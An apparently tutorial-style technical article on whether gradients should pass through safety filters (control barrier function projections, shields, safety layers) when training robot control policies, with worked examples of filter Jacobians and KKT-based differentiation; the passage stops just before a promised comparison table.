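# Should Gradients Flow Through Safety Filters During Policy Training?

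## Policies, safety filters and three ways to combine them

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Engineers fit these filters to drones, walking robots and vehicles when nobody can show in advance that the learned controller will always act safely. The safety argument then depends on the filter, which is often far simpler than the controller.

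Training algorithms adjust a neural network's parameters using gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. If a safety filter changes the network's output before the system acts on it, the designer has to decide whether to compute gradients through the filter, keep the filter but stop the gradients at the network's output, or train without the filter. The same filter can produce quite different controllers depending on this choice.

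### Policies, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $x_t$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed). The policy $\pi$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, maps the state to an action $u_t$. The system moves to a new state and yields a reward. Training aims at a high return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

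$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The algorithm has no access to the equations behind the rewards, so it has to estimate the return from experience. Most current methods use a critic, a second network that predicts the return. One kind of critic, $q(x,u)$, predicts the return after action $u$ in state $x$ if the policy chooses all later actions. Another, $v(x)$, predicts the return from the state alone. The advantage, $a(x,u) = q(x,u) - v(x)$, measures how much better action $u$ is than what the policy achieves on average from state $x$.

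There are two common ways to turn these predictions into a change of the policy, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, set them out side by side. For a policy that outputs a single definite action, the algorithm differentiates the critic with respect to that action:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi(x)\, \nabla_u q(x,u)\right]$$

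Here $J$ is the expected return. The factor $\nabla_u q$ gives the direction in which a slightly different action would have raised the predicted return, and $\nabla_\theta \pi$ translates that direction into parameter changes. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the standard example. For a policy that outputs a probability distribution and draws its action at random, the algorithm can instead weight log-probabilities by the advantage:

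$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[a(x,u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u \mid x)\right]$$

Actions that turned out better than average become more likely, and the others less likely. This formula does not measure how the return would change if the action changed slightly. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is widely used in robotics, builds on this second form.

### The safe action set and the closest safe action

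An action that does no harm now can make harm unavoidable later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Once its inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. Their filter therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although it still has room.

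The safe action set contains the actions after which the system can still be kept safe, given its current state. Markgraf and colleagues write it as the actions that satisfy a constraint $s(x,u) \le 0$. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds it from the largest region of states that some policy can stay in forever. An action is safe if it keeps the state inside that region. The paper calls a filter perfect if it always outputs an action from the safe set and never changes a proposed action that is already in the set.

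That leaves open which safe action should replace an unsafe one. Some filters hand over to a fallback controller. Others, and these matter most for questions about gradients, choose the closest safe action. With $u$ for the proposed action and $\tilde u$ for the executed one, this projection is

$$\tilde u = \Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,w) \le 0$$

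The factor of one half only simplifies the derivative. If the safe action set is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two safe actions is also safe, exactly one safe action is closest to the proposed action, so the filter's output is unique. The correction is the difference between the proposed and executed actions, and an intervention is a step where the correction is not zero.

### A robot and a wall

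To use the projection one needs a concrete constraint. A control barrier function (CBF) is a common source of one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function $h(x)$ that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe, and from dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The action must then satisfy

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

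The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. $L_f h$ is the part due to the system's own drift, and $L_g h\,u$ is the part due to the action. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so $h$ can fall quickly when it is large, but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero and must not fall at all once it gets there. Since the condition is linear in $u$, finding the closest action that satisfies it is a quadratic program, so such a filter is called a CBF-QP. With a single condition and no actuator limits, the solution is a short formula and needs no solver.

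Suppose a point robot moves on a plane and its action is its velocity, so that $\dot x = u$. A wall stands at $x_1 = 1$ and the robot is at $x_1 = 0.8$. Let $h = 1 - x_1$, the distance to the wall, and let $\alpha(h) = h$, a gain of 1. Then $\dot h = -u_1$, the condition becomes $-u_1 \ge -0.2$, and the robot may approach the wall at a speed of at most 0.2. If the policy proposes $(1.0,\ 0.5)$, the closest permitted action is $(0.2,\ 0.5)$. The filter reduces the velocity towards the wall and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged, because it does not affect $h$.

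The limit falls as the robot advances, to 0.1 at $x_1 = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $x_1 = 0.99$. A robot that always moves at the limit is $0.2e^{-t}$ from the wall after time $t$, so it approaches the wall without reaching it. The gain determines how early the braking starts. With a gain of 5, the limit at $x_1 = 0.8$ would be 1.0, and the same proposal would pass unchanged. A filter's corrections therefore depend on the designer's caution as well as the danger, which matters later when counting them.

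### Shields and safety layers

Two papers gave the field much of its vocabulary. The earlier one, by Alshiekh and colleagues, is the source of the water tank example. They compute a "shield" before training begins, using a coarse model of the environment and a safety specification in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows"). A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of safe actions, like a mask over the words a language model may produce next. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and overrides the choice if it is unsafe.

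When a post-posed shield replaces the agent's proposed action with another, someone has to decide what reward the agent should record for its original proposal. The same decision arises in every later method. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest assigning the proposal either a punishment or the reward that the replacement earned. If it is punished, the agent learns to avoid unsafe proposals, though they are not guaranteed to disappear entirely. If it receives the replacement's reward, an unsafe proposal may well end up in the optimal policy, since the shield always turns it into a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

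Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, moved the correction into the policy network. They had systems such as data-centre cooling in mind, where actions are continuous and nothing may overheat, even on the first day of learning. Their safety layer is the last layer of the policy and solves the projection above. Its constraints come from a small network that predicts how an action will change each safety-relevant measurement one step ahead, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Because this prediction is linear in the action, and they assume that at most one constraint binds at a time, the projection reduces to a few arithmetic operations that are differentiable almost everywhere.

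On four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundary, DDPG with this layer never violated a constraint in ten training runs per task. DDPG with penalties in the reward often did, and on the spaceship tasks only the version with the layer learned anything useful. However, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that such a layer tries to prevent a violation only at the next step and does not ensure that a safe action will still exist after that. The tasks had a wide enough safety margin at the walls that this limitation did not lead to violations.

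### Three setups and what reaches the policy

With a deployment-only filter, the designer trains the policy without a filter and adds one afterwards, so the policy gets no information about the filter. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), for example, adds a CBF-QP to a trained policy that controls a robot's joint torques, without retraining the policy. In the wall example, the robot drives at $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ during training and hits the wall after 0.2 time units. It can learn about the wall only from the crash, and only if the reward registers the crash. The usual complaint about this setup is chattering, in which the policy repeatedly commands actions that violate a limit it never encountered in training, the filter repeatedly corrects them, and the machine jerks.

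When the filter is part of the environment, it corrects every action during training, but the learning algorithm treats it as part of the outside world. The robot moves at $(0.2,\ 0.5)$, and that motion determines the next state and the reward, but the algorithm stores them with the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own actions, such as PPO, have to store the proposal. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' data may store the executed action instead, treating it as an expert demonstration. The filter therefore influences the policy through the resulting states and rewards, and nothing in the data marks a step as corrected unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

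A critic meant to describe the bare system should learn from the executed action. But if the filter is fixed, the state and the proposed action together determine the executed action, so a critic that learns from proposals consistently describes the robot with its filter on. Oh and colleagues build their whole theory on that reading. Bista (2026) argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the critic should always learn from the executed action, since otherwise it ties outcomes to actions the robot never took, but this is too strict as a general rule.

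With the filter in the policy, the correction is the network's last layer. The critic evaluates the executed action $(0.2,\ 0.5)$, and the chain rule carries its gradient back through the filter to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde u = \nabla_u \Phi(x,u)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(x)$$

The new factor $\nabla_u \Phi$ describes how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. Only this setup gives the policy direct information about the filter's shape, and it requires a differentiable filter. The factor enters through updates that differentiate a critic. Updates that weight log-probabilities do not differentiate through the action, so under them the two training setups differ less or not at all.

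| Setup | Action carried out in training | Action that gets the credit | Filter's derivative in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-only filter | Proposed | Proposed | No |
| Filter in the environment | Corrected | Usually the proposed one | No |
| Filter in the policy | Corrected | Corrected | Yes |

The names in use don't match these distinctions. "Post-hoc filter" is the most confusing, because people use it both for a filter added after training and for one that acts after the policy at every training step. The phrase describes the filter's position in the signal path but leaves out whether the policy ever trained with it. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same device can serve both. Alshiekh and colleagues count it as an advantage of the post-posed shield that it works during learning or on a policy that no longer changes. However, a policy that gets its filter after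 training has learned without any corrections, while one trained with the filter may never have acted without it.

The phrase "training through the filter" misleads in the other direction. *FAITH* (2026), a method for high-dimensional systems, uses it for a policy that PPO trains in a filtered system, where the filter is part of the environment. An existing design is best judged by what the algorithm stored and what it differentiated, regardless of the label.

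### Performance, safe training and the policy on its own

Some people who ask whether gradients should flow through the filter want to know how well the policy and filter perform together, others whether training itself is safe, and others whether the policy would be safe without the filter.

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal in the filtered environment, run through the same perfect filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. This result doesn't require a gradient through the filter. But it concerns the end point of learning and gives little information about how long a real algorithm takes to get there or whether it gets stuck. The filter's derivative could help or hurt with both.

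Safety during training hardly depends on whether gradients flow through the filter. Both setups that train with the filter execute only corrected actions, so the same filter gives them the same protection from the first step. A filter added only at deployment gives no protection during training, which is harmless in a simulator but may rule the approach out on hardware.

None of the setups guarantees that the policy is safe without the filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that safety holds for the filtered action, so "the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee". The policy may still have learned to be safe, but that has to be measured.

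Internalisation, the desired outcome, means that the policy itself proposes safe actions. One way to gather evidence of it is to run the policy with the filter on and record the corrections, for example their average size or the intervention rate, which Bista lists among the standard metrics. Another is to run the policy with the filter off. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this for 100 episodes with each trained policy and records the value of the barrier function at every step.

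A reasonable standard requires both few corrections and safe behaviour with the filter off, because the wall example shows that neither is enough alone. A policy that always proposes $u_1 = 0.1$ from $x_1 = 0.8$ triggers no intervention for a full time unit and only small ones after that, but without the filter it drives into the wall at time 2. A policy that moves at speed 1.0 and stops abruptly at $x_1 = 0.95$ is safe on its own, but a filter with gain 1 would correct it on nearly every step of the approach. Dalal and colleagues provide evidence only about the corrections. Their videos colour the spaceship red in proportion to the correction, and the red becomes rarer as training proceeds. The videos show an untrained policy with the layer off, but the trained one only with it on.

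Reliance is the opposite condition, in which the policy performs well, or safely, only while the filter corrects it. It appears as a gap between filter-on and filter-off results, which may be in the return, the number of violations, or both. Whether reliance is a fault depends on whether the filter will stay on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies for competitive games and keeps the same filter in place afterwards. The policy is supposed to learn to cooperate with the filter, so a poor filter-off result would not matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take the same view of their drones.

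Other designers want to remove the filter at deployment. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters a humanoid robot's actions during training and reports that the policy "internalizes the safety constraints", so that the robot can climb stairs and avoid obstacles with no filter running. *HULK* (2026) takes the same approach to train humanoids to walk while exerting force on objects. Its simulator executes the filtered action, but the policy learns from the action it originally sampled, and an extra reward favours small corrections. *HULK* removes both the filter and this reward at deployment. Reliance on the filter would be a serious defect in such a robot. *HULK* also acknowledges that the deployed policy no longer has the barrier function's guarantee.

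## How to differentiate a safety filter

When the filter is part of the policy, every update requires the factor $\nabla_u \Phi$, the filter's Jacobian matrix. With one constraint, this matrix has a short formula. With many constraints, a numerical solver usually finds the executed action, and the Jacobian comes from differentiating the equations that the solution satisfies.

### One constraint

The CBF condition is linear in the action, so it has the form $a^\top w \le b$ for a candidate action $w$, with

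$$a = -L_g h(x)^\top, \qquad b = L_f h(x) + \alpha(h(x))$$

The vector $a$ (unrelated to the advantage $a(x,u)$) is perpendicular to the boundary of the safe action set and points toward the unsafe side. For the robot at $x_1 = 0.8$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0.2$.

If $a^\top u \le b$, the proposal is already safe and the filter returns it. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs along $a$. So $\tilde u = u - \lambda a$ for some positive $\lambda$, and inserting this into $a^\top \tilde u = b$ gives $\lambda = (a^\top u - b)/\lVert a\rVert^2$. One formula covers both cases:

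$$\tilde u = u - \frac{\max(0,\ a^\top u - b)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\, a$$

Differentiating each case with respect to $u$ gives the Jacobian:

$$\nabla_u \Phi = \begin{cases} I & \text{if } a^\top u < b \quad \text{(inactive)} \\[4pt] I - \dfrac{a a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2} & \text{if } a^\top u > b \quad \text{(active)} \end{cases}$$

The second matrix removes the component of a vector along $a$. If the policy's proposal moves further towards the unsafe side, the correction grows by the same amount and the executed action does not change.

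In the wall example the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ makes the constraint active, and the Jacobian is

$$\nabla_u \Phi = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the critic's gradient at the executed action is $(3, 1)$, so that the predicted return rises three times as fast with speed towards the wall as with sideways speed. The policy receives $(0, 1)$, which pushes it to increase its sideways speed but gives it no signal about its speed towards the wall.

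A wall parallel to an axis hides part of what happens. Take an oblique constraint with $a = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $b = 1$, and let the policy propose $(1, 1)$. Then $a^\top u = 1.4$, the excess is 0.4, and the executed action is $(1,1) - 0.4\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.76,\ 0.68)$. The Jacobian is now

$$\nabla_u \Phi = \begin{bmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the gradient $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1.44,\ -1.08)$. The second component has changed sign. On this boundary, more of $u_2$ leaves less room for $u_1$: raising the proposed $u_2$ by 0.1 moves the executed action by $(-0.048,\ 0.036)$, which lowers the predicted return by 0.108. The filter's derivative therefore does more than delete a part of the gradient. It also tells the policy how the constraint trades one component of the action against another.

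The ReLU unit in neural networks is a simple relative of this filter. It outputs $\max(0, z)$, which replaces a negative number with the closest non-negative one. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji et al., 2026) writes a layer of ReLU units as a projection QP, which makes a network with one hidden layer a special case of a policy that solves a QP. A ReLU unit with a negative input has zero slope, so it passes no gradient. A safety filter with an active constraint also blocks the gradient, but only in the direction $a$.

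### Differentiating the optimality conditions

With several constraints, nobody knows beforehand which of them will bind, and a solver has to find out. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the normals $a_i^\top$, and let $b$ now hold all the limits. The solution of the projection satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints:

$$\tilde u - u + A^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(a_i^\top \tilde u - b_i) = 0, \qquad A\tilde u \le b, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

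The first condition means that the correction is a weighted sum of constraint normals, where the multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the weight on constraint $i$'s normal. The second means that $\lambda_i$ can be non-zero only if the executed action lies on the boundary of constraint $i$.

The implicit function theorem makes these conditions useful for training. It concerns equations that define a solution without a formula for it. If the equations change smoothly and their matrix of derivatives with respect to the solution is invertible, the solution changes smoothly too, and a linear system gives its rate of change. Here only the first two conditions are equations. If the proposal moves by $du$, the executed action and the multipliers move by $d\tilde u$ and $d\lambda$, where

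$$\begin{bmatrix} I & A^\top \\ D(\lambda)A & D(A\tilde u - b) \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} d\tilde u \\ d\lambda \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} du \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and $D(\cdot)$ places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. Each lower row belongs to one constraint. If the constraint is inactive, its multiplier is zero and the row reduces to $d\lambda_i = 0$. If it is active with a positive multiplier, the row reduces to $a_i^\top d\tilde u = 0$, so the executed action can move only along the boundary. With one active constraint, solving the system gives back the formula above.

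Training does not need the whole Jacobian, only its product with the critic's gradient $g$. The backward pass solves the transposed system once:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & A^\top D(\lambda) \\ A & D(A\tilde u - b) \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} d_u \\ d_\lambda \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} g \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The vector $d_u$ is the gradient with respect to the proposal, and ordinary backpropagation carries it into the network. In the wall example, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $g = (3, 1)$, so the three equations are $d_{u,1} + 0.8\,d_\lambda = 3$, $d_{u,2} = 1$ and $d_{u,1} = 0$. Solving them gives $d_u = (0, 1)$, as before, and $d_\lambda = 3.75$.

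In each training step, the program computes $A$ and $b$ from the state, the policy proposes $u$, and the solver returns $\tilde u$ and $\lambda$. The critic then evaluates $\tilde u$ and returns $g$, and one linear solve turns $g$ into $d_u$. The derivative does not depend on how many iterations the solver needed in the forward pass.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, apply the same theorem to safe action sets with curved boundaries. They obtain

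$$\nabla_u \Phi = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along the active boundaries. $H$ is the identity plus a term for the curvature of the constraints. For linear constraints $H = I$ and the Jacobian is simply $NN^\top$. In the oblique example $N = (0.8,\ -0.6)^\top$, which reproduces the matrix above.

A curved constraint boundary also weakens the gradient along the boundary. Suppose a thruster limit restricts the action to a disc of radius 1 and the policy proposes a vector of length 2. The filter shortens it to length 1, so turning the proposal by a small angle moves the executed action only half as far as the proposal. This halves the gradient along the boundary, and the gradient shrinks further as the proposal moves farther outside the disc. CBF constraints are linear in the action and do not have this effect,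 but a limit on the length of a force or velocity vector does.

### From OptNet to current solvers

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) turned this calculation into a neural network layer. It differentiates the KKT conditions of a quadratic program, including the inequality constraints. Sensitivity analysis of optimisation problems is much older, but earlier work in machine learning mostly differentiated through the steps of an iterative solver, which enlarges the network and becomes awkward with constraints.

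OptNet uses an interior-point solver, which approaches the optimum from inside the constraints and factorises a version of the KKT matrix at every iteration. Factorising takes time proportional to the cube of the problem size, while solving with the finished factors takes time proportional to its square. The backward pass can reuse the last factorisation, so computing the gradient adds little computation. On a GPU, the solver took 0.18 seconds for a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

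The layer was originally built for a different purpose than safety filtering. In the best-known OptNet experiment, the network had to learn the constraints, which were the rules of 4×4 Sudoku, from solved puzzles. The designer of a safety filter already knows the constraints and usually wants them to stay fixed.

OptNet requires the user to put a problem into standard matrix form by hand. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos et al., 2019) removed that step with a package called cvxpylayers. The user writes the objective and constraints almost as they would on paper, and the software translates them into a cone program, a general form that covers every convex problem. The layer consists of a linear translation (plus constants) into that form, a solver, and a linear translation of the solution back. The chain rule then needs only the derivatives of these three pieces,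 and differentiating the two translations takes little compute. The package restricts how parameters may enter the problem. For example, it does not allow a product of two parameters. This hardly matters for a CBF filter, because the program can compute $a$ and $b$ beforehand and pass in their values.

Newer solvers use the same method but run faster. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan et al., 2026) keeps the problem data, the iterations and the gradients on the GPU, where the simulator and the policy already run. In a test that tuned the cost weights of a quadrotor controller that plans 20 steps ahead, with 256 simulated flights per update, training ran 4.6 times faster than with QPAX and 7.8 times faster than with Moreau, two other differentiable solvers. The loss curves of all the solvers nearly coincided, so the choice of solver affected training time but not what the controller learned.

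In these tests the backward pass took only about 5 to 6% of the time for an update, while the forward solves took most of it. Removing the filter's derivative therefore saves little computation if the filter still runs at every training step. This may not hold for older software. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forward and backward step on its GPU solver is 101 to 137 times faster than with cvxpylayers. Those problems are investment portfolios of 5,000 assets, far larger than a typical safety filter, so the ratio does not predict the speedup for a robot's filter.

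### Several active constraints

Each active constraint removes one more direction from the gradient, provided its normal is not a linear combination of the other active constraints' normals. If the wall example also has a ceiling that limits the upward velocity $u_2$ to 0.3, the proposal $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ becomes $(0.2,\ 0.3)$. Both constraints are then active and the Jacobian is the zero matrix, so any critic gradient, such as $(3, 1)$, reaches the policy as $(0, 0)$.

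Markgraf and colleagues use the term action aliasing for the underlying effect, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and earn the same return. At the wall, every proposal $(u_1,\ 0.5)$ with $u_1 \ge 0.2$ has the same result, and at the corner a whole quadrant of proposals does. The loss of rank comes from the geometry, so no solver can remove it, but how much it harms learning depends on how the policy is updated.

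Each active constraint removes one direction from the gradient, so the gradient vanishes after fewer constraints when the action has fewer dimensions. With a two-dimensional action, two active constraints are enough to eliminate it. A humanoid with 29 actuated joints loses one direction in 29 for each active constraint, so a single intervention leaves most of the gradient intact. If the filter's quadratic program includes actuator limits, a motor at its limit removes a direction just as a nearby obstacle does.

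A constraint that the proposal violates may be inactive at the solution. Suppose the wall limit $w_1 \le 0.2$ and the oblique limit $0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 \le 1$ both apply, and the policy proposes $(1, 1)$, which violates both. The closest safe action is $(0.2,\ 1)$, where the oblique constraint is inactive, so the Jacobian is that of the wall alone. Applying the one-constraint formula first for the oblique limit and then for the wall would give $(0.2,\ 0.68)$, which is safe but not the closest safe action. Backpropagation would then turn the gradient $(3,1)$ into $(-0.48,\ 0.36)$ rather than $(0, 1)$. Dalal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that at most one constraint is active.

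There is also an exact formula for any number of constraints. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, derive it from the KKT conditions. If $A_{\mathcal I}$ and $b_{\mathcal I}$ contain only the active constraints, the executed action and its Jacobian are

$$\tilde u = u - A_{\mathcal I}^\top (A_{\mathcal I} A_{\mathcal I}^\top)^{-1}(A_{\mathcal I} u - b_{\mathcal I}), \qquad \nabla_u \Phi = I - A_{\mathcal I}^\top (A_{\mathcal I} A_{\mathcal I}^\top)^{-1} A_{\mathcal I}$$

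With one constraint, this reduces to the earlier result. With more, it is hard to find which constraints are active because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly. Mestres and colleagues therefore first try the combination from the previous time step. They check that its multipliers are non-negative and that its action satisfies the remaining constraints, and they search again only if this check fails.

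The guess is usually right because the obstacles constraining a robot rarely change between time steps. For three simulated quadrotors with 54 barrier constraints and 18 input limits, the method called a solver at 112 of 2,000 time steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than solving every time. Mestres and colleagues also used the formula to filter actions during PPO training, but they placed the filter in the environment, so they did not need its derivative. The formula consists of ordinary matrix operations, so standard automatic differentiation can handle it without a special layer.

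### Boundary cases and infeasible problems

The Jacobian has a different value on each side of a constraint and no single value when the proposal lies exactly on the boundary. There the constraint is weakly active, meaning that it holds with equality but its multiplier is zero because the filter corrects nothing. Both entries of its row in the KKT system are then zero, so the matrix has no inverse. If the policy at the wall proposes exactly $u_1 = 0.2$, the gradient $(3, 1)$ could pass back through the filter as $(3, 1)$ or $(0, 1)$, depending on which side of the boundary is used to compute the Jacobian.

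Amos and Kolter prove that for a strictly convex problem with independent equality constraints such points have measure zero, so a randomly chosen problem almost never hits one. Gros and colleagues disregard them for the same reason. Software must still handle these points, and cvxpylayers uses the least-squares solution when the matrix in its linear system has no inverse. For the small system above, least squares would return $(1.5,\ 1)$, halfway between the two candidates.

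A similar blending occurs in interior-point solvers that stop early on purpose. They replace the condition $\lambda_i (b_i - a_i^\top \tilde u) = 0$ with a small positive value $\mu$, which rounds off the kink. For one constraint of unit length with remaining room $s = b - a^\top \tilde u$, the Jacobian becomes

$$\nabla_u \Phi = I - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s}\, a a^\top$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, the filter slows the robot at the wall to 0.188 instead of 0.2, and the first component of the gradient is about 0.045 instead of 0. The policy therefore gets a weak signal, which points towards the wall. Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026) object in *Elastic ODYN* that such gradients reflect the smoothing rather than the true sensitivity of the constrained problem. The gradients do differ from the exact derivative, but the error shrinks as $\mu$ decreases.

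Redundant constraints cause a different failure. If two sensors report the same wall and the designer adds a constraint for each, the executed action and its derivative are as well defined as before, but the multipliers are not unique because their total can be divided between the two constraints in any proportion. The KKT matrix is again singular. Song and colleagues add small terms to its diagonal, which keeps it invertible and changes the gradient only slightly.

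A more serious problem arises when no action satisfies all the constraints. Suppose a wind pushes the robot towards the wall at speed 0.5, and its motors can add at most 0.2 in each direction. At $x_1 = 0.8$ the CBF condition requires $u_1 \le -0.3$, which the motors cannot deliver. The quadratic program therefore has no solution to execute or differentiate. A barrier function designed around the motor limits would have kept the robot out of this position, but designers often write the barrier and the limits separately, and the problem can then occur.

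The usual remedy is a slack variable $\delta$ that allows a violation at a price:

$$\min_{w,\ \delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w-u\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top w \le b + \delta$$

A smaller $\gamma$ penalizes violations more heavily. If the motor limits stay hard and $\gamma$ is small, the filter in the windy example outputs full reverse, $u_1 = -0.2$, with a slack of 0.1. Papatheodorou and colleagues build their solver around such squared penalties and allow relaxed and hard constraints in the same problem. Its gradients exist even when the original problem has no solution, which matters in training because partly learned parameters often produce contradictory constraints.

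The penalty changes the filter's output even when the original constraints can be satisfied. With one active constraint, the relaxed problem has the Jacobian $I - aa^\top/(\lVert a\rVert^2 + \gamma)$. In the original wall example with $\gamma = 0.01$, the robot moves at 0.208 where the limit is 0.2, and the gradient's first component arrives as 0.03. The slack variable lets this small gradient through because it allows a small violation of the limit. A large enough penalty on the absolute value of the violation would enforce the limit exactly, but Papatheodorou and colleagues reject it because it brings back the kinks. A designer who needs the exact limit can solve the hard problem and switch to the relaxed one only when the hard one has no solution.

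When constraints conflict, the penalties also determine which ones are violated. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) analyses a solver with separate penalties for different constraints. The solver converges to a "closest feasible problem" that keeps the most important constraints and violates the others as little as possible. In a safety filter, a collision limit can therefore take priority over a comfort limit. The designer should set this priority explicitly rather than leave it to a default weight.

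### What else receives a gradient

The backward pass gives a gradient for every number in the quadratic program, not only the proposal. The gradient for the limit $b_i$ is $\lambda_i d_{\lambda,i}$, which in the wall example is $0.8 \times 3.75 = 3$. This is the part of the critic's gradient that did not reach the policy. The return would rise if the robot could approach the wall faster, but changing the proposal cannot make it do so, so the effect appears in the limit's gradient.

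The gradient also flows through the limit $b$ to the quantities that determine it. In the wall example, $b = \kappa\,(1 - \hat x_1)$, where $\kappa$ is the gain, here 1, and $\hat x_1$ is the estimated position, here 0.8. The gradient with respect to $b$ is 3, so the gain receives a gradient of $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ and the position estimate receives one of $-3$. If both are trainable, an update that raises the predicted return increases the gain and moves the estimate away from the wall. Both changes loosen the filter, even though the wall has not moved. Designers sometimes train a filter's parameters on purpose, but then they need a safeguard against this incentive.

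Vega and colleagues go furthest in using these gradients. In their architecture the quadratic program itself is the policy, with trainable costs and constraints and a trainable map from its solution to the action:

$$z^\star = \arg\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top H_\theta z + (F_\theta x + q_\theta)^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_\theta z \le h_\theta,\ \ E_\theta z = b_\theta$$

$$u = C_\theta z^\star + d_\theta$$

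The subscript $\theta$ marks what training may change. There is no separate proposal for a filter to correct. The program's form determines which controllers are possible, and the training objective selects one of them. A program equivalent to a small ReLU network learned to swing up a pendulum on a cart, while another that plans ahead with a model of the dynamics works as a conventional predictive controller.

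Gradients also reached the state estimator in a controller tested on hardware. A small Crazyflie quadrotor had to hold its position in a crosswind of 5 metres per second, and training in simulation tuned the controller's costs together with the gains of an observer that estimates the wind's effect. Over five flights, the trained controller settled faster than two hand-tuned ones and removed their steady position error. Training the estimator through the program was clearly useful here, but the loss consisted mainly of tracking error, so a wrong wind estimate increased it. If the loss instead rewards speed past a safety limit, a wrong estimate can lower the loss.

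To keep the constraints out of training, one applies a stop-gradient to them. This operation, called `detach` in the software library PyTorch, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. With $\operatorname{sg}$ for stop-gradient, the filter computes

$$\tilde u = \Phi(\operatorname{sg}(\hat x),\ u)$$

and treats its own parameters in the same way. The executed action is the same as before, and so is the gradient to the proposal, while the gain and the estimator receive nothing from the filter. In cvxpylayers the equivalent is to request gradients for $u$ and not for $a$ and $b$.

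Whether a stop-gradient on the state removes part of the correct gradient depends on where the state came from. In an update that uses a critic, the state is usually a recorded number, so there is no gradient to remove. Vega and colleagues and Song and colleagues instead differentiate through whole simulated trajectories. There, an early action changes the later position and therefore the later limit, so the path through the constraint is part of the correct gradient. A stop-gradient on the simulated state would leave out the effect of driving fast now on how hard the policy must brake later. In that case, it is safer to stop the gradient at the parameters of the filter and the estimator, and to leave the path through the simulated state open.

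### Treating the filter as the identity

Some designers want the filter's output in the forward pass but not its Jacobian in the backward pass. A straight-through gradient pretends that $\nabla_u \Phi = I$. It needs one line of code,

$$\tilde u = u + \operatorname{sg}\big(\Phi(\hat x, u) - u\big)$$

because the stop-gradient turns the correction into a constant. The robot still executes the safe action, and the critic's gradient arrives at the network unchanged. The method works with any filter, including one that switches to a fallback controller and has no useful derivative.

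The table compares the variants for the wall example, with the critic's gradient $(3, 1)$ at the executed action.

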